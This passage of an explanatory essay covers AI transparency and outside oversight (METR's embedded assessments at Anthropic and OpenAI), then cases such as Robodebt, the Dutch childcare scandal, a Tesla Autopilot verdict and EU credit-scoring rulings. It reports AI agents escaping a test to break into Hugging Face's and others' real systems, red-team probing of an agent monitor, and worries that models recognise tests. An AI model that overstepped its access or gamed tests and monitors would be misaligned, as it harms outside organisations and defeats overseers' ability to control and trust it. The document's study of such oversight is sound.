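The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The 2025 fall does not show how much companies' disclosure changed, because that edition also changed the companies and some of the indicators. It added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which all scored poorly, although the other ten companies still averaged only about 46. It also introduced new indicators on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports for the researchers scored considerably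 higher, so a low score can mean either that a company is secretive or that it put little effort into reporting.

Companies disclosed the least about the data and computing power used to build their models, and about how people use the models and with what effects. They were more open about the models themselves. A buyer could probably get information about training data more easily than information about effects, since the developer has the training information and could share it in confidence, while information about effects may not exist anywhere. Companies earn points on each indicator for making information public, so even IBM's score of 95 isn't evidence that its customers use its models well.

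The gap matters more for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A bad summary does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent may send an email or change a file itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents under six headings: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. It gives no overall score. The researchers used the public information they could find and what developers told them by email.

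The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no testing by outsiders for 23. A developer may have tested its agent and kept the results private, so these gaps, like blanks in a government register, don't show that no testing was done. The researchers also say there is no clear answer to the basic question of which fields people deploy the most important agents in. A regulator could not learn from an inventory of an agent's features whether it was handling benefit claims.

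### Assessors with a desk in the building

Outsiders can learn more about a model if the company gives them access. OpenAI says it has given independent testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests in areas including hacking ability and deception. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, has gradually gained access to more than the models themselves. For a review of an Anthropic report in October 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on information from four companies about how they used and monitored AI internally. Those companies also approved which non-public facts METR could publish.

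Such access became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic soon reported that its own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Companies began to promise permanent assessors, and Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

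Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, describes the terms of METR's arrangement with Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

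OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The scope may restrict assessors more than redactions or delays do, because an assessor who finds something worrying outside it may have no right to investigate.

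Preparing for outside scrutiny can lead a company to find problems that its own search missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation but was connected to the internet and got into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

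Assessors can also test a safeguard by attacking it. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks in 2026 testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in the spring also found several. Tests like these are better evidence of how a company behaves than a published policy on monitoring, although a three-week search cannot show how many weaknesses remain.

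### Agreeing with a conclusion and not the argument

METR's reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, show how useful access is to outside assessors. In the report, Anthropic assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The part on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be able to do much harm covertly, that severe misalignment nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably catch some of the harmful behaviour that remained. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

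In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's assessment from October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

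These judgements are consistent, just as an engineer can agree that a bridge is safe while only bicycles use it and still reject the calculation that it will hold lorries. The argument relies partly on limits to what models can do, and that part weakens with every new release. A reader who saw only that METR "agreed the risk was low" would miss that METR might soon no longer agree.

Access also affected the verdict. The METR reviewers read an internal version containing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

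Jurkovic and colleagues wrote this under older and seemingly worse terms than those Anthropic announced that month. They saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and they changed no conclusions in response to its comments. In November METR published two further pieces, with far more access, on whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research:

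| | October review | November reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment | AI that speeds up AI research |
| What METR could see | The internal risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other data |
| What Anthropic could do to the text | Veto it or redact any part | Redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative on the pace of research |

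METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the increase to AI's help with the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold and that the August report understated the acceleration.

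Five days later, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but the filing does not prove this. The influence of outside review is clearer in a case from May, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about automated research. METR then issued an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

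### Evidence that readers cannot check

Anthropic justified the November redactions on the grounds that the information could help other developers move faster. This is a better reason than most claims of trade secrecy, since speeding up everyone's research is one of the dangers under discussion, but it also serves Anthropic's interest in staying ahead of competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, say which of them depended on redacted evidence, and print a table of what it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

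METR told readers less about withheld evidence in the spring. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the February report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that outsiders could not see, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold them. The November table is an improvement, but the right to redact "any non-public information" is broader than the categories in Anthropic's October announcement. Readers of future reports will need to check which of the two applies.

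METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to combine it. This ambiguity makes the redactions matter more, because readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and other experts shown the same evidence might disagree.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, values outside verification but worries that talk of it is premature. She argues that AI companies make no standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled method of measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good test results may only mean that training taught the model to do well on tests. She wants the evidence made public so that researchers can work out what the standards should be.

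Cotra's argument also explains why the cryptographic proofs that Kroll and colleagues favour would not help much here. An organisation can prove that it applied a fixed rule to a fixed file without revealing either, but it cannot prove that "the risk is low" in this way. The drawback of Cotra's remedy is that some of the evidence really could help competitors or criminals. A compromise would be to show the redacted material to a second, unconnected group of assessors and publish both opinions. If they disagreed, readers would know how much the conclusion depended on who assessed the evidence. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

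### Who depends on whom

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence to restrain Anthropic, and that Anthropic can ask it to leave, which a bank cannot do with its examiners. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. Gyges points out that such ties could disqualify a financial auditor.

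Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published the terms, and the promise not to veto reports answers part of the criticism. METR also accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies provide access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it does not need Anthropic's money, but it could not do this work without the access Anthropic provides. METR still criticised the company sharply in the October review, though that does not show what it would do if it might lose the laptops over a harsher report.

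Money is a more obvious problem in Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Accenture will also evaluate Anthropic's models, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting AI. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of paying them.

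In Bovens's terms, METR can question the actor and pass judgement, but it can impose only informal consequences, such as a damaged reputation. These consequences can be substantial for a company that is about to sell shares. They depend on investors, journalists and officials reading the reports, and on the company continuing to let METR write them.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Even an assessor who can read a company's files relies on employees to explain what they mean and point out what is missing from them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not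 about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain further.

Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. In their joint letter, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its short-term interests. The researchers also write that they fear OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, have discouraged open disagreement.

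Both accounts could be partly true. A company may welcome an assessor, have good reasons to control what information leaves the company, and still punish somebody for a disclosure the assessor needed. Without seeing the messages and the policy, an outsider cannot tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. There is also no public evidence yet that other employees now tell METR less.

However, the effect on oversight does not depend entirely on who is right. Employees who read that a colleague lost his job over how he talked to an assessor, and who do not know what he did wrong, have good reason to say as little as possible. The assessor would not notice, because silence leaves no redactions to count. Ruster's review found a similar fear among software engineers.

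OpenAI's agreements with METR and the other assessors followed about five weeks later. The agreements' redaction rules cover what an assessor may publish, but not what an employee may safely say. A company could settle what employees may say by putting in writing which subjects they may discuss with an assessor, promising not to punish them for doing so in good faith, and telling the assessor whenever it disciplines someone over such a conversation. Anthropic encouraged its staff to treat METR's staff as colleagues, which is friendlier than saying nothing, but a company can withdraw encouragement more easily than it can withdraw a term in an employment contract.

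### Government tests and ordinary use

A government could supply the authority to stop a release, which METR lacks. Under an executive order of June 2026, American officials can examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The framework is officially voluntary, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was withholding information about how it tests. The public can read METR's reasons, though with gaps, but it cannot check whether the officials who can stop a release test for the right things or treat companies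 alike.

All of these assessors concentrate on rare and enormous harms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* treats customers' use of its models as a less likely source of catastrophe than use inside the company. That focus is sensible for a report on catastrophes, but it leaves out everyday harms, such as a social worker being given a bad summary. METR could work in Anthropic's offices for a year and not meet anyone who had read such a summary.

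A council that uses a model for care assessments could check this itself without access to the model. If staff compared a random 200 summaries with the original documents and found mistakes in 40, the council would know that about 20 per cent of its summaries contained mistakes, give or take six points. It could send the result to its vendor, and several councils could pool their results to give the developer a figure it cannot produce alone. Councils would have to repeat the check whenever the developer replaced the model, so each would need a contract that entitled it to notice of the change.

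## Official inquiries and court cases

A court can order an organisation to hand over documents and make its staff answer questions, and so can a royal commission, an independent inquiry set up by a government. METR, by contrast, needs Anthropic's permission to work inside the company. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme examined a programme that unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. According to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the overview by the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, the government produced over 958,000 documents and 115 witnesses gave evidence.

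The researchers who interviewed council staff or read registers had nothing comparable. But governments set up inquiries only after something has gone badly wrong. If a lawyer had stopped Robodebt in 2014, no commission would have examined the advice, and few people would know that the safeguard had worked. Inquiries can therefore explain in detail how safeguards failed, but they can't establish the failure rate.

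### A year's pay divided by 26

Australian welfare recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases their benefit on what they earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared these reports with figures employers had given the tax office, which often covered a whole year. It asked recipients to explain any discrepancy. If they did not reply, could not explain it or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights.

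Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She truthfully reports that she earned nothing while on benefit.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The total for the year is correct, but the software has moved half of it into fortnights when she had no income. If her benefit was A$500 a fortnight, and earnings of A$1,000 would have reduced it to nothing, the department would demand 13 × A$500 = A$6,500, although she owes nothing. It could also add a 10 per cent penalty of A$650. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many welfare recipients have casual or seasonal work.

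Robodebt did not use machine learning. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of the automation as an "extremely rigid" system of business rules. The scheme therefore lacked one of Burrell's three sources of opacity, the complexity of machine learning. Anyone who knew the rule could check its results with a calculator. This makes the scheme a good test of whether an understandable rule is enough to prevent harm.

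Human Services had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. Its staff used to review about 20,000 discrepancies a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. The new scheme was meant to cover 866,857 cases from three financial years with as little staff time as possible. Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

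### Five years of warnings

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme existed. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers the law would have to change. The proposal Cabinet considered the next month did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary.

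Human Services put the scheme fully online in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. It deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Only about 40 per cent of recipients had made contact in the pilots, so the department could have expected to average most people's income. By late January 2017 it had used income averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debts.

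Outsiders still worked out that averaging caused errors. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister about them. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, noticed the problem in 2017. He remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

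The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could examine the business rules and ask for legal advice. Social Services first gave him a new opinion from 2017 that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no law. When he pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 opinion and told him the process had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. Holmes found that this claim was untrue and made no sense. In April 2017 the Ombudsman nevertheless reported, with a good deal of input from Human Services, that the rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report against their critics.

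The Ombudsman had access to the rules but reached the wrong conclusion because he accepted a poor legal argument from officials who were concealing the facts, not because he misread the software. A professor and a charity reached the right conclusion without access to the rules.

People with a debt could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister recounts that the tribunal was questioning averaging from 2016, and that tribunal member Terry Carney made the first of five decisions against it on 8 March 2017. Human Services did what the tribunal ordered for each person who won, but went on averaging everybody else's income. It did not appeal the decisions to a higher tier of the tribunal. The tribunal did not publish these first-tier decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of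 them.

The departments twice more avoided a general answer on whether averaging was lawful. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but the advice was never finalised and the department did not act on it. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, Human Services recalculated it as zero in the hope of ending the case. That September the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence that the person's earnings were steady. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November and settled a second case, Deanna Amato's, with a court declaration that averaging alone was not enough to prove a debt.

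Bovens's definition of accountability fits each of the tribunal hearings. The department explained itself, the tribunal judged the explanation, and the department cancelled or recalculated the debt. But an organisation that gives in to each person who appeals can keep applying its policy to hundreds of thousands of others. The imaginary housing office with a secret rule and a powerful tribunal had the same weakness, because the tribunal would correct ten files and leave 190 wrong.

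Publishing the averaging rule would have helped more recipients understand what to appeal against. It probably would not have stopped the scheme, since the critics already knew the rule and the government dismissed them. The government would have found it harder to dismiss the 2014 legal advice or the tribunal's decisions if these had been published. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, only two of which deal directly with automated decisions. Those two call for a clear way to seek review, business rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine, and a body with the power to audit such systems. Others would require departments to attach legal advice to Cabinet proposals, help the Ombudsman, and record their reasons if they leave legal advice in draft.

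### What compulsion added

Comparing two settlements of the same class action gives a rough idea of how much difference the commission's documents made. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved a payment of A$112 million in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government had also promised to cancel about A$1.76 billion in debts and refund the A$751 million it had collected. Murphy thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful and preferred to assume "a stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy.

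The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants did not have in 2021. These gave them grounds to allege misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Jonathan Beach set aside the earlier settlement orders and approved up to A$475 million in further compensation. The new settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. According to SBS, about 125,000 people have registered.

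The documents do not account for the whole increase. A new government, which had set up the commission itself, agreed to pay more, and the settlement covered more people. Because the case was settled, no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance.

In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 not to investigate. After complaints, the commission's inspector found that its head had mismanaged a conflict of interest, and the commission reopened the matter. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), concludes that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It finds that Mark Withnell of Human Services intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It also finds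 that the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was the responsible minister in early 2015, did not engage in corrupt conduct.

Holmes had taken a harsher view of those four, although both inquiries could compel evidence and worked from mostly the same documents. The second inquiry demanded more from the two departments but received mostly duplicates. What people had known and intended remained in dispute, and documents seldom settle that unless somebody wrote it down. For example, Holmes had found that a senior official told the consultancy PwC not to deliver a critical report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission ordered PwC to produce any record of such an instruction and received eight documents. None mentioned one, which could mean either that nobody gave the instruction or that nobody recorded it.

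Compelling witnesses to answer questions can also make them harder to prosecute. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions in its investigation were not admissible in a criminal trial. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that witnesses lose the right to stay silent, but prosecutors cannot use their compelled answers against them. The public therefore probably learned more than it would have from a trial, but the two officials may suffer little beyond damage to their reputations. In Bovens's terms, the inquiry got a fuller account but gave up some of the possible consequences.

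### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefit. An algorithm was one part of this disaster, although people often describe it as the cause.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score applications by risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model considered whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that the officials could not see why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

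The debts were so large because of the law, or at least because of how the authority read it. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and those who could not prove that they had paid their full share could lose the whole year's benefit. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld this reading until October 2019. Officials also labelled many parents as grossly negligent or deliberate offenders, which denied them an affordable payment plan, and stopped benefits for whole groups of families. In the best-known group, of about 300 families, officials first suspected the childminding agency the families used, not individual parents with high scores.

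An invented example can separate these contributions. Two groups each contain 1,000 parents, and each parent receives €10,000. In both groups, one parent in ten cannot prove a payment of €100. Officials check the parents the model selects, 200 from the first group and 100 from the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Parents checked | 200 | 100 |
| Parents with a missing payment | 20 | 10 |
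| Total repaid if each loses the whole benefit | €200,000 | €100,000 |
| Total repaid if each loses only €100 | €2,000 | €1,000 |

The model makes the first group pay twice as much as the second, and the legal rule makes every parent with a missing payment pay a hundred times what she otherwise would. Random checks would have removed the discrimination, but some parents would still have received a demand for €10,000 over a missing €100.

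Earlier access to the model would have exposed its use of nationality, and parents could have challenged it. Access would have revealed nothing new about the all-or-nothing rule, which judges had been applying openly for years. Some of the missing information was not technical. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote that it had treated parents in the best-known group wrongly and should compensate them. The authority did not follow her advice, much as the Australian departments disregarded their own legal advice. A parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), criticised ministers, officials, the parliament that had made the law and the judges who had upheld it. The government resigned the following month.

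### Blaming the person at the controls

Officials who check applications without knowing why a model flagged them can easily end up answering for its mistakes. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", in which the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the technology, and often its maker, much as a car's crumple zone buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a situation for which automation had poorly prepared them.

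A jury in Miami considered a similar question in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

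Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's compensatory damages at $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which together are a third of the total of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

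McGee fits Elish's description only in part, because he chose to look for the phone and keep his foot on the accelerator. A driver who was watching the road and had a second to react would be a better example. Still, Tesla's defence would have put all the blame on McGee, and the jury rejected it. Civil law let the jury divide the fault. If the only proceeding had been a prosecution of McGee, nobody would have had to decide Tesla's share.

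The two sides also disputed the crash data. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that the car had sent a record of the collision to Tesla soon after the impact, but that the company told the plaintiffs it did not have the key data. An expert working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding anything and attributed the episode to a mistake. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected the obstacle but failed to respond properly.

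Access to the system's records probably mattered more in this case than in Robodebt or the Dutch affair. Without the data, the jury would have had to rely much more on McGee's memory and Tesla's account. The plaintiffs needed a log of a few seconds and did not need the weights of a neural network. They also needed someone who could find the log after Tesla had said it was missing, because the power to demand a document is little use if the other side wrongly says it doesn't exist, whether by mistake or deliberately.

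Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, that limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

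### When a score counts as a decision

The Miami jury could divide responsibility between the driver and the maker because both had contributed to the crash. In credit scoring, by contrast, the company that calculates the score can say that the lender decides, and the lender can say that it only received a number. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023.

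The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. People subject to such decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A person who had been refused a bank loan asked the German credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated their credit score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that it had not made the decision to refuse the loan.

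According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the bank would have to explain a score to the applicant without knowing how it was calculated, while the agency that calculated it would have no duty to explain. Cobbe, Veale and Singh's term "accountability horizon" describes the same gap, which the Court closed by placing the duty to explain on the agency.

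The test still depends on what the lender does. In *SCHUFA* the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low, but an applicant usually can't know whether her own bank does the same. New York City's hiring law has the same difficulty, because it covers a score only if the employer gives it enough weight. The European test is easier to use in one respect, because a company can't escape it just by calling its score advice. Courts look at how much the company's customers rely on the score.

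*SCHUFA* left open how much the company must explain. That question came up in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming a trade secret.

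The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what happened next. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had not told CK enough. It had given her a score and said that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting". The ruling was final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already done its duty, although it had told her nothing more since the ruling. CK challenged the city's decision in a second court, whose expert thought she should receive at least:

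- the personal data behind each factor, such as her address and date of birth
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. She could then have checked whether the company had treated her like everybody else, which Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. The Viennese court had reason to want a check, because the information the company gave CK suggested her credit was very good.

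In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

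This last suggestion is a counterfactual explanation. "You would have passed at another address" is little use to someone who wants to argue that her address should not count. The duty to say which data the company used is more useful, because CK can spot the mistake if the company has her old address, and can at least object to the use of her address if it is correct.

The Court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. Countries cannot impose a general ban on access to trade secrets, as Austria had done. This resembles the closed housing office and its tribunal, except that CK must still receive an explanation she can use, even if the formula stays secret.

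CK's is the only one of these cases in which access to the system's workings was what the person asked for. Access could show her whether the company had made a mistake, but it would not oblige the phone operator to give her a contract. These rights already apply to scores, whereas the AI Act's separate right to an explanation will not apply until the postponed rules on high-risk systems do. But CK won her case in October 2019, and the Court of Justice did not explain what she was entitled to until more than five years later. It then sent the case back to Vienna, because it interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute.
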